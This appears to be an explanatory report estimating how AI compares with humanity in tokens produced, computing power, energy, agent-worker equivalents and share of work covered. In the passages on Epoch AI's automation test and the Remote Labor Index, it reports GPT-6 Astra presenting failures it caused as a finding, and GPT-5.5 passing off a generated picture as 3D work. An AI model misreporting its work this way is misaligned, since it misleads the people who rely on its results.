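If silent thought is included, people still produce far more words than AI systems. Generated tokens would have to rise about 18-fold from 72 trillion to match human thought at 10 bits a second per person, and about 56-fold to match 16 hours of thought a day at 380 words a minute. All the tokens both companies process, including text their models reread, come to less than a quarter of the lower human estimate.

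### What a token count misses

Prices give a rough idea of how unequal tokens are. For Doubao 2.1 Pro, ByteDance charges 6 yuan per million tokens of fresh input, 1.2 yuan for cached input and 30 yuan for output, according to Securities Times. An output token therefore costs 25 times as much as a cached one. At those prices, the model's reply to the median SemiAnalysis request, with 95% of its input cached, makes up about 9% of the bill but less than 0.5% of the tokens. Prices reflect computing costs and what customers will pay, so they don't measure intellectual worth either, but they come closer than treating all tokens alike.

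The number of tokens behind an answer also varies with the model. Thompson estimates that reasoning models use 10 to 40 times as many tokens per question as models that answer directly, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used 17 times as many per request as its predecessor. On a hard problem, the extra tokens can turn a wrong answer into a right one, but when someone asks for the capital of France, they raise the total without improving the answer. If an engineer found a way to reach the same answers with half the reasoning, the token count would halve, but the data centre would be no less capable and could answer more questions.

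Thompson's 176 trillion tokens of human speech and writing include greetings and household arguments, so a low average value per token is not peculiar to machines. But people rarely talk in order to raise their word count, whereas some companies have given their staff a reason to use as many tokens as possible. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* describes a culture of "tokenmaxxing", with internal leaderboards that rank employees by consumption. Altman said that OpenAI's top user consumed about 100 billion tokens a month. At Thompson's rate, it would take more than 150,000 people to say and write that much. Sunil reports that the programmer Peter Steinberger posted a screenshot showing 603 billion tokens in 30 days, worth $1.3 million. The same conversion equates that to the output of nearly a million people, but nobody would credit Steinberger's agents with that much intellectual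 work.

Customers have begun to object to the bills. Uber now limits each employee to $1,500 a month for each AI programming tool, and Amazon has reportedly scrapped its leaderboard, with a senior executive telling staff not to use AI for its own sake. Microsoft charges by consumption, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in October 2026 that he did not want customers to feel they were "token-maxxing", according to Millward. If such limits spread, token totals could grow more slowly while useful work keeps rising, because customers would probably cut the least useful tokens first.

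## How many human brains' worth of computing do data centres hold?

A token count depends on what customers ask for. The chips in data centres limit how much they could ask for, and people have long tried to compare that limit with the human brain. The comparison requires an estimate of a brain's computing power, which is uncertain by a factor of about 10,000, and an estimate of the computing power of the world's AI chips, which is probably right to within a factor of two.

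### Estimating the brain in FLOP/s

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the fullest attempt to estimate the brain's side of the comparison. Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any mental task a brain can do, given the right software. This differs from asking how many FLOP/s a brain performs, since neurons don't do arithmetic as chips do. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge nearby is made of steel. No number of bricks is "equivalent" to the steel, but one can work out a number that would do the job, though fewer might be enough.

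His main method counts signals between nerve cells. A neuron that fires sends an electrical pulse, called a spike, to junctions known as synapses, where it raises or lowers the voltage of the next cell. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. Carlsmith assumes that an average synapse receives between one spike every ten seconds and one every second:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second

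In the simplest model, each signal takes one operation, because the computer only has to add the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving cell. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough, as synapses seem to have at most a few dozen distinguishable strengths. In real synapses, though, the channels that let charged particles into the receiving cell take some milliseconds to open and close, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 operations per spike for that alone. The computer must also work out when each neuron fires and how its synapses change with learning. Allowing up to 100 operations per signal takes the top of the range to 10^17 FLOP/s. The full range, 10^13 to 10^17, spans a factor of 10,000 because the number of synapses and the firing rate are each uncertain by a factor of ten, and the work per signal by a factor of a hundred.

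Some older estimates are higher because they assumed that neurons fire much more often. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used 100 spikes a second and arrived at 10^17 operations. But a 2003 calculation that Carlsmith relies on found that if neurons averaged 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain receives.

Another method starts from a part of the nervous system that engineers can already imitate. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the work of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, with a billion calculations a second. He scaled this up to 10^14 calculations a second for the whole brain. Carlsmith trusts this method less, because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain and nobody knows what most of the brain's circuits do.

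Physics also limits how much computing a brain can do. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information gives off a minimum amount of heat, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 2 × 10^22 bits a second. This limit rules out very little, but Carlsmith considers it unlikely that matching a brain would take more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and people usually quote that figure.

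Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher, warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates. The consensus at a workshop on copying a brain in software was between 10^18 and 10^25. However, those participants had the harder goal of reproducing the brain's workings as well as matching its abilities.

### The stock of AI chips

The best figures for computing capacity come from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates how many AI chips the largest designers have sold, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Its *AI Chip Sales* covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. In January 2026 the total was over 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI later put sales through the end of 2025 at 20.2 million.

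Epoch AI estimates that the stock of computing capacity tripled during 2025, which implies about 12 million H100-equivalents in the middle of that year. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity then grew 2.6-fold in a year. That makes about 30 million by mid-2026, and at the same pace the total would reach about 50 million by the end of the year.

Epoch AI rates chips by their speed at 8-bit precision. At 8 bits, an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, twice as many as at 16 bits. If Carlsmith is right that 8 bits are enough, an H100 has the computing power of two brains rather than one, by his central figure.

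| FLOP/s per brain | H100-equivalents that match 8.3 billion brains, at 16 bits | The same, at 8 bits | Brains' worth in the mid-2026 stock, at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 83 million | 42 million | 6 billion |
| 10^14 | 830 million | 420 million | 600 million |
| 10^15 | 8.3 billion | 4.2 billion | 60 million |
| 10^16 | 83 billion | 42 billion | 6 million |
| 10^17 | 830 billion | 420 billion | 600,000 |

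At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, all the AI chips in the world have the computing power of about 60 million human brains, less than 1% of humanity's total. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2, the largest single data centre, would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, which would equal about 2.2 million brains.

If matching one human brain takes 10^13 FLOP/s, data centres may already have more computing power than all human brains combined. Matching humanity would then take 42 million H100-equivalents running at 8-bit precision, and the stock passed that number in the autumn of 2026 if sales kept up their recent pace. If matching one brain takes 10^17 FLOP/s, the mid-2026 stock is too small by a factor of about 14,000. Better data on chips would hardly narrow this range, because nearly all of the uncertainty is about the brain.

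The totals cover chips that the designers have delivered, including some that still lack a building or a power supply. Outsiders can't easily check how many. Epoch AI's survey of individual data centres had found 5.2 million H100-equivalents in operation by the end of March 2026, but it concentrates on the largest sites.

### Comparing energy

A human brain runs on 20 watts, so 8.3 billion people's brains use 166 gigawatts. Running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full power would take about 30 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI, or 18% of that. The chips account for 12 of those gigawatts, and cooling, networking and other equipment account for the rest. Since the 30 gigawatts includes the equipment that supports the chips, a like-for-like comparison would also include the bodies that support the brains. A whole human body uses about 100 watts, which raises the human total to 830 gigawatts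 and reduces the 18% to less than 4%.

Data centres come much closer to humanity in energy use than in computing power because, at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, their chips are far less efficient than brains. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1,500 watts per H100-equivalent, including cooling. At that rate, one brain's worth of computing takes about 740 watts, 37 times what a brain uses. At 10^13 FLOP/s per brain, it takes about 7 watts, which makes the chips more efficient than brains. Energy use is a poor measure of intellect, since an inefficient data centre would score higher than an efficient one that did the same work.

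Altman made his own energy comparison in India in February 2026. He argued that critics compare the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question, even though training a person also takes energy, including about 20 years of food. He thought it fairer to compare the energy a trained model and an adult each use to answer the same question, and he believed AI had probably caught up by that measure.

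The figures mostly support Altman. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the final training of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, consumed as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. That equals the energy use of 200 Americans over their first 20 years, or of thousands if we count only their food. Companies also use several times as much computing on experiments and abandoned versions as on a model's final training. But millions of people can use one trained model at the same time, so its training takes far less energy per user than a person's upbringing.

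Ostrovsky also estimates that a free chatbot uses around 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A brain uses that much in just under two minutes, and a whole body in about 20 seconds. Altman is therefore probably right about any question that a person would have to think over or look up. AI agents use much more energy than chatbots, and whether he is right about them depends on the task.

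His argument is weaker as a defence of building data centres. People eat whether or not they answer questions, so giving a question to a chatbot adds to the world's energy use without saving any of the 20 years of food.

### Earlier comparisons

Martin Hilbert and Priscila López made one of the first careful counts of the world's computing power in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011). They estimated that in 2007 the world's general-purpose computers could together carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions a second, and that this capacity had been growing by 58% a year. They compared it with the nerve impulses in a single human brain, at most about 10^17 a second. Less than twenty years ago, then, researchers could treat the two as roughly similar. The AI chips sold by mid-2026 perform about 9,000 times as many operations a second as all the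 computers in that count, though at lower precision.

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil had already published forecasts much like Altman's. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that machines would supply more than 10% of the combined computing capacity of humans and their computers by 2019, and more than 99% by 2029. He assumed that a brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, twenty times Carlsmith's central figure. By that standard the 2019 forecast failed badly, because even the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 provided only about 1/400 of the capacity needed to reach 10%. Counting phones and laptops would not have closed the gap. The 2029 forecast would require the capacity of AI hardware to grow more than 200,000-fold in three years.

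At a lower figure of 10^13 FLOP/s per brain, however, AI chips passed 10% of the combined total by the end of 2024, so Kurzweil was only a few years early.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil set later dates than Altman's. He expected machine computation to match that of all living people in the early 2030s, and by 2045 to produce a billion times as much intelligence each year as all humanity had in 2005. His figure for the early 2030s was at least 10^26 calculations a second, about 1,700 times the total capacity of AI chips in mid-2026. If that capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach 10^26 around 2034, so his forecast may be nearly right about hardware.

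### What operations per second leave out

Having enough computing power to match a brain is useless without the software. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But Carlsmith points out that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, at 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, exceeded the top of his range for the computing power of a human brain, but no one could make it do what a person does. AI has improved enormously since then, and much of that improvement came from better models, which counting chips doesn't measure.

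In 2025, Epoch AI compared the brain method with one based on the tokens that OpenAI's models produced. For the brain method, it estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them for inference. Allowing for the fact that chips are idle much of the time, this came to roughly 10^25 operations a day, the equivalent of about 100,000 people if a brain performs 10^15 operations a second. The token method gave the equivalent of about 7 million workers on the tasks those models could do. The second figure is 70 times the first, although Epoch AI wrote 500 times, which does not fit its own numbers.

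Part of the gap arises because the token method assumes that people work eight hours a day, whereas the brain method assumes they think around the clock. Correcting for that raises the brain method's estimate from 100,000 to about 350,000 and cuts the gap to a factor of 20. The rest would disappear if a brain were equivalent to about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is well within Carlsmith's range. The models may also need less computation than a brain for these particular tasks, as a pocket calculator does for long division.

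Epoch AI's check also shows how much of the hardware is unavailable at any moment. By the method in the table, OpenAI's 1.1 million H100-equivalents matched 2.2 million brains. Excluding training, experiments and waiting time removed about 95% of them. The same adjustment would reduce the world's computing from 60 million brains to about 3 million. OpenAI's share for inference had probably risen by then, since Epoch AI found that most of its computing in 2024 went to experiments. The human total should be adjusted too, because people sleep for a third of the day and about a quarter of them are under 15 and still learning, but this only halves it.

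Chips sit idle mainly because they must fetch numbers from memory before calculating with them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the example of Kimi K2.6, a model made up of a trillion numbers called parameters, running on racks of 72 Nvidia chips. When the model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens together, and its speed is limited by arithmetic. When it writes, it produces one token at a time, and for each one the rack must reload 500 gigabytes of parameters and the cache for that conversation, which leaves much of the arithmetic hardware idle. Serving hundreds of users at once helps because one load of the parameters serves all of them, but each user's cache is separate and grows with the length of the text.

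Epoch AI estimated that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input. With 128,000 tokens of input, which is closer to the work of agents, the same chips could generate only 500 million tokens a second, although the number of FLOP/s is the same.

Counting by memory gives far fewer brains than counting by operations per second. If each of a brain's 10^14 synapses needs one byte, a brain takes up 100 terabytes. The racks in Epoch AI's estimate have about 800,000 terabytes of fast memory, enough for 8,000 brains, whereas their operations per second are equivalent to those of about 16 million. The memory count probably understates the machines' capacity, because hundreds of sessions can share one set of parameters, while every person needs a separate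 set of synapses. Kimi K2.6 can also do a great deal with half a terabyte.

Epoch AI has since introduced an Inference Performance Index. Its *AI chips* says the index takes account of memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Li found that by this index, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that its computing power grew 2.6-fold. So even for machines alone, counting operations understated the growth in what they could do.

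## How many workers' worth of AI agents could the hardware run?

AI hardware can also be measured by estimating how many AI agents it could run at once and how many full-time employees would work the same hours. Published estimates range from about 7 million to 8 billion employees. They cover different chips and years, but much of the gap comes from the choice of model.

In 2022, before there were useful AI agents, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued in the essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the computers that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Training a model takes vastly more computing than running one copy, so a company that can train a model can also run many copies of it.

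Dario Amodei gave the idea its best-known name, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he expected that by about 2027 the hardware used to train a model that capable could run millions of copies of it, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Karnofsky and Amodei were describing future AI at least as capable as people, but Epoch AI has since done the calculation for existing models.

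### OpenAI's hardware in 2025

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimated how many people's work OpenAI could do with GPT-5, counting only tasks GPT-5 could manage. It started from OpenAI's inference chips, equivalent to about 480,000 H100s, which could perform roughly 10^25 operations a day at 5% to 30% of their maximum speed.

A model performs roughly two operations per token for every parameter it uses. OpenAI keeps GPT-5's size secret, but Epoch AI guessed that it used between 50 billion and 300 billion parameters for each token:

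10^25 operations per day ÷ 100 to 600 billion operations per token = about 17 to 100 trillion tokens per day

As a check, Epoch AI also estimated the number of tokens from ChatGPT's traffic. ChatGPT was probably sending 4 billion messages a day by September 2025. At an average of 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for developers using the API, that came to 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods gave a central figure of 19 trillion, about twice the number Altman used in his thought experiment that December. Google's figure of 35 trillion a day, which Epoch AI found reassuring, offers little support for the estimate because it counts processed tokens.

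The next step was to turn tokens into workers, and Epoch AI did this in two ways. The first used the speed of human thought. Someone who thinks at 380 words a minute for an eight-hour day gets through about 240,000 tokens:

19 trillion ÷ 240,000 = about 80 million workers

The second relied on work by METR, a research organisation that times people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that took a person an hour. For an eight-hour day, that is 800,000 to 8 million:

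19 trillion ÷ 0.8 to 8 million = about 2.4 to 24 million workers

The results differ because the first conversion treats a token from GPT-5 as equal to a token of human thought. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 needed between 3 and 33 times as many tokens as a person would think in the same working time. A programmer can sometimes see what is wrong with code without putting it into words, while a model has to write out its reasoning and may try several fixes. For other work, such as translation, Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 can use far fewer tokens than a person thinking at 380 words a minute.

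Epoch AI combined the two conversions into a central estimate of 7 million workers, more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. The 90% confidence interval runs from 400,000 to around 300 million. The article's abstract gives a higher figure than the central estimate, "tens of millions".

OpenAI had only a small share of the world's AI hardware. If every owner of AI chips had used them as OpenAI did, the mid-2026 stock of about 30 million H100-equivalents would have matched about 190 million workers, again only on tasks within GPT-5's abilities. The confidence interval would be just as wide in proportion.

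### Chips shipped through 2027

A year later Epoch AI made a second estimate, this time for the whole world's hardware. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, summarise the method. It starts from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, because manufacturers can't make enough of it and the shortage limits how many chips they can produce. From projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027, Li calculated how many chips like Nvidia's GB300 the industry could build, and then how many agents those chips could run:

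concurrent agents = GB300-equivalent chips × agents per chip

full-time equivalents = concurrent agents × 168 ÷ 40

The second line converts agents into workers. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so one session that never stops runs for as many hours as 4.2 employees work.

According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the chips could run between 30 million and 170 million concurrent agents on frontier models, which would work as many hours as 140 million to 720 million full-time employees. Claude Fable 5 needed the most hardware per agent of the five models compared, and the chips could run 30 million to 60 million agents on it. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, needed the least, and the chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on it, equivalent to 8 billion full-time employees. Replacing a frontier model with DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore multiplies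 the number of agents by between 11 and about 60.

Agents per chip is a fairly new measurement. In June 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis released AgentPerf, which replays recorded programming sessions, including the agents' use of tools. Nvidia says the test counts how many sessions a system can serve while meeting set targets for the wait before the first token and the speed of the rest. A GB300 running DeepSeek V4 Pro supported 57.5 agents and the older H200 only 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*.

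That 41-fold difference is far larger than the difference in the two chips' arithmetic speed. Nvidia attributes it to the design of its racks, which link 72 chips closely enough to work as one. Spreading a large model over that many chips leaves more memory on each for the sessions' caches. But Callahan reports in *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark* that Artificial Analysis developed the test with Nvidia, so a result that favours Nvidia's newer product should be treated with some caution.

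At 57.5 agents per chip, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300s. If Li's total was close to that, each chip could run only one to five sessions of a frontier model.

Li and Bye also estimated that if 20% of the computing power served paying customers at October 2026 API prices, companies would earn between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue had been growing fivefold a year. If that continued, it would reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027. The companies may therefore be building for even faster growth.

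A reader objected beneath the article that the assumption about prices is a big one. Stewart reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter for three years. After another five quarters at that rate, it would be 4% of its October 2026 level. Revenue per chip would fall by less, because part of the decline comes from models that need less hardware and because many customers move to better models. Still, $2.6 trillion looks more like a measure of how much hardware is coming than a forecast of sales. Li and Bye themselves warn that demand may not keep up and that delays in building data centres could leave chips idle.

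### Comparison with the human workforce

The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, estimates that roughly 3.6 billion people are in work. The number of knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information, is less certain. Two independent analyses of AI hardware, *Compute as People* and *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, use 1 billion without giving a source. Li and Bye cite an estimate of 100 million for the United States, which is 29% of its population. One billion is 12% of the world's population, and this lower share seems plausible given how many people in poorer countries work on farms.

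| Hardware and model | Full-time equivalents | Compared with 1 billion knowledge workers | Compared with 3.6 billion people in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's inference chips in 2025, GPT-5 | 7 million | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| AI chips shipped 2025–2027, frontier models | 140–720 million | 14–72% | 4–20% |
| AI chips shipped 2025–2027, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 billion | 800% | 220% |

The first row measures output on tasks GPT-5 can do, while the other two measure only hours. If all the chips shipped through 2027 ran agents using frontier models, those agents would work fewer hours than the world's knowledge workers. If the agents used DeepSeek V4 Pro, they would work more than twice as many hours as everyone with a job combined. That is still only about a third of the hours all people spend awake, which come to about 23 billion full-time equivalents.

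### Why other counts are lower

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimated only 6.8 million digital employees for early 2026. It assumed a world total equivalent to 6 million H200 chips, with 60% available for inference, and 15 agents per eight-chip server, each writing 100 tokens a second. Fifteen agents per server is just under two per chip, which is not unusually low.

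Most of the difference comes from the working hours and the chip count. The author assumes that digital employees work 40 hours a week, which leaves the hardware idle more than three quarters of the time. Running the same agents around the clock would supply 28 million full-time equivalents. The chip count is also low, since Epoch AI put sales through the end of 2025 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents, and an H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100. Correcting for both raises the figure from 6.8 million to about 95 million. That is still below Epoch AI's range for frontier models, but Epoch AI includes chips that manufacturers had yet to make and sets none aside for training.

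The article's other two methods also gave small numbers. One divided the world's AI revenue, about $90 billion a year, by the price of running an agent on a frontier model, which gave 5 million to 9 million digital employees. That is how many agents customers' spending would cover, which can be far fewer than the hardware could run. The other assumed 10 gigawatts for inference and 650 watts per agent, which gave 15.4 million.

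*Compute as People* used a different method to reach 8 million workers, less than 1% of the world's knowledge workers. It used METR's results to estimate that $80 of API use did about 13 hours of expert work, or roughly $6 an hour. That was half the price of renting an H100 for an hour, so the paper inferred that one H100 could replace two experts on tasks the models could already do. It then multiplied two by the 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had installed by the end of 2024.

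However, the 8 million work day and night, unlike the billion people. Measured in 40-hour weeks, they do the work of 34 million people, or 3.4% of the billion, and each H100 does the work of 8.4 full-time employees. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate implies about 15 employees for each chip that OpenAI used for inference, which is close given how rough both methods are. The total in *Compute as People* is low mainly because it counts the chips of 2024. The paper projected that falling costs alone could provide enough computing to cover 10% of knowledge workers in 2026 and all of them in 2027.

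### What an hour of an agent's time is worth

Li and Bye's figures count hours, but an hour of an agent's time may be worth more or less than an hour of a person's. The token figures allow a rough comparison. A session that writes 100 tokens a second produces 2.9 million in eight hours. GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do a day's worth of METR's software tasks, so eight hours of a session would be worth between about a third of a working day and three and a half days. Treating an agent's hour as equal to a person's is therefore a reasonable first guess for programming, though newer models may need more or fewer tokens.

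The number of agents also depends on how fast each one runs. A server that writes 1,500 tokens a second in total could run 15 agents at 100 tokens a second each, or 30 at 50. The 30 agents would get no more work done than the 15, so a count of agents needs to include their speed, as in AgentPerf.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading AI company could use 6% of its computing power to run about 1 million copies of its best model at 50 times human thinking speed. Running continuously, those copies would work as many hours as 4.2 million people working 40 hours a week. Because they think 50 times faster, they would do as much thinking as 210 million such workers.

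Speed also depends on the task. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimates that agents can produce code and documents 10 to 100 times as fast as a person without AI. But in OSWorld-Human, a 2025 study, agents that had to click through menus in ordinary desktop software took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people did, and slowed down as a task went on. Those results may be out of date for the best models. Still, it would be wrong to use one speed multiplier for all office work, even if agents could do all of it.

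A session also differs from a worker in how it spends its time. In one set of tests cited in *Compute as People*, agents wrote about 499,000 tokens in an eight-hour run, or 17 a second, and read about 29 million. An agent waiting for a program to finish needs memory for its cache but no arithmetic, so the chips can serve other sessions in the meantime. A count based on 100 tokens a second may therefore understate how many agents the hardware could run. But an agent can also start several more sessions to search files or check its work, so a job that one person could do may occupy five sessions and be counted as five workers. Counting sessions would also include every hour of a session that ended in failure.

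Some of the hardware has to train models, but Li and Bye's main figures assume that every chip runs agents. When they estimated revenue, they reserved only 20% of the hardware for paying customers. If 44% of the hardware runs agents, matching OpenAI's 2025 share for inference, the 140 million to 720 million full-time equivalents on frontier models become 62 million to 317 million. At 20%, they become 28 million to 144 million.

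Frontier models also run only where their developers allow it, and Epoch AI found that the top laboratories were not using much of the world's AI hardware. By contrast, anyone with suitable chips can download and run DeepSeek V4 Pro. Even on 20% of the hardware, it could supply the equivalent of 1.6 billion full-time workers, more than the estimated number of knowledge workers in the world.

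## How much of human intellectual work can AI do?

AI agents add no capacity on tasks they cannot do, so any count of agents must be scaled down to reflect the share of intellectual work they can do. If one adds up capacity task by task, data centres also can't overtake humanity until agents can do more than half of that work.

### Hours, wages and importance

Any figure for coverage depends on how much each task counts. One can weight tasks by the hours people spend on them, by the wages people earn for them, or by how much depends on doing them well. Suppose a small engineering firm has a model that writes good reports and does calculations reliably but chooses poor designs:

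| Work | Hours a week | Pay per hour | Share of a project's success, in the owner's opinion | Can the model do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and paperwork | 50 | $30 | 10% | Yes |
| Calculations and code | 30 | $60 | 20% | Yes |
| Choosing a safe design | 20 | $150 | 70% | No |

The model can do 80% of the firm's work measured by hours, 52% measured by wages ($3,300 of the $6,300 weekly payroll), and 30% measured by importance. Hours and wages come from the firm's books, while importance is a matter of opinion. Wages are still a poor substitute for importance, because they also depend on how many people can do a job and how well they bargain.

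Weighting work by importance can also increase AI's measured share. A model that only settled famous mathematical conjectures would cover almost none of the world's working hours or wages, but mathematicians might think it did much of the important work in their field.

Researchers have used all of these weights. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) weights tasks by hours and finds that about 80% of working time in the United States goes on tasks "exposed" to robots or language models. Tasks exposed to robots take up 34% of working hours, which leaves about 46% exposed only to language models. Exposure is a weaker standard than coverage, however, because robots can do most of the work exposed to them only in limited settings.

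OpenAI's test GDPval comes closer to weighting by wages. It covers 44 occupations, chosen mainly for their contribution to total wages in the largest sectors of the American economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, because for many tasks the best models already aren't worth their price. Their own test has 206 tasks from fields where they expect frontier AI to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and biology, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. That selection makes sense for comparing the newest models, but its gaps mean the test can't measure how much of all human work AI can do.

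### Complete pieces of work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on the work of Epoch AI's own staff, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and Epoch AI marked the results by the standards it applies to its employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

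The 65% score is the share of marking criteria that the work met, not the share of the job that AI can do. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

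The test also has a feature that keeps scores down. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to get it right first time in most attempts, and now partly automates that step in its daily work. If a test drops whatever AI has mastered, the average can stay well below 100% while coverage rises. In November, Epoch AI tried six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met its standard for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

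The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and the data company Scale AI introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025). It consists of 240 real commissions in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that the commissions came from 358 freelancers on the job site Upwork and were worth more than $144,000 in total. They took a professional 28.9 hours on average, and half took more than 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

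The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects when the index appeared in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in the results the Center for AI Safety published in July 2026. Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by November, according to Anthropic's figures in Hinchcliffe (2026), *The Looming Labor Cliff*. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 21.3% and 20.8%.

The human evaluators matter because an AI judge tried in their place scored some models too generously. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, it ranked the models in roughly the right order but gave two new ones more than twice the scores that people did. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, although its 3D model was crude and had no textures. To notice this, a judge had to open the 3D file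 in the right program, and agents were still weak at operating such software. Agents have since become faster at using a computer, though speed alone would not help a judge spot a fake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, with updated software, GPT-6 Astra completed tasks on the Mind2Web test 1.9 times as fast as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Every project on the index counts equally, whether it took a professional an hour or a month. Weighting by hours probably wouldn't change the scores much, because in the July results success did not fall as projects got longer. Transcribing music is quick for a skilled person, but the models couldn't do it. They took minutes to finish some digital art and programming projects that would take a person hours.

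GDPval gives much higher scores. Its judges compare work by AI and experienced professionals without knowing which is which, and OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 won or tied in about 71% of comparisons. The same model succeeded on 2.5% of projects in the Remote Labor Index. GDPval leans towards documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while the index includes a lot of 3D modelling, video and sound, where models have been weaker. The measured share of work that AI can do can therefore vary almost thirtyfold with the choice of tasks.

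Both tests probably overstate AI's ability to replace whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on them to go along with real usefulness. But the tasks come with clear instructions and most of what is needed to do them, so even a very high score would not show that AI could do all the work of a profession.

### How long a task can AI finish?

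METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, concerns the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR averages the times of the professionals who complete each task, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that average. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to one half. It does not measure how long the model itself works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

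A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

By May 2026 the best models were too capable for METR's tasks, which could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling every 3.6 months.

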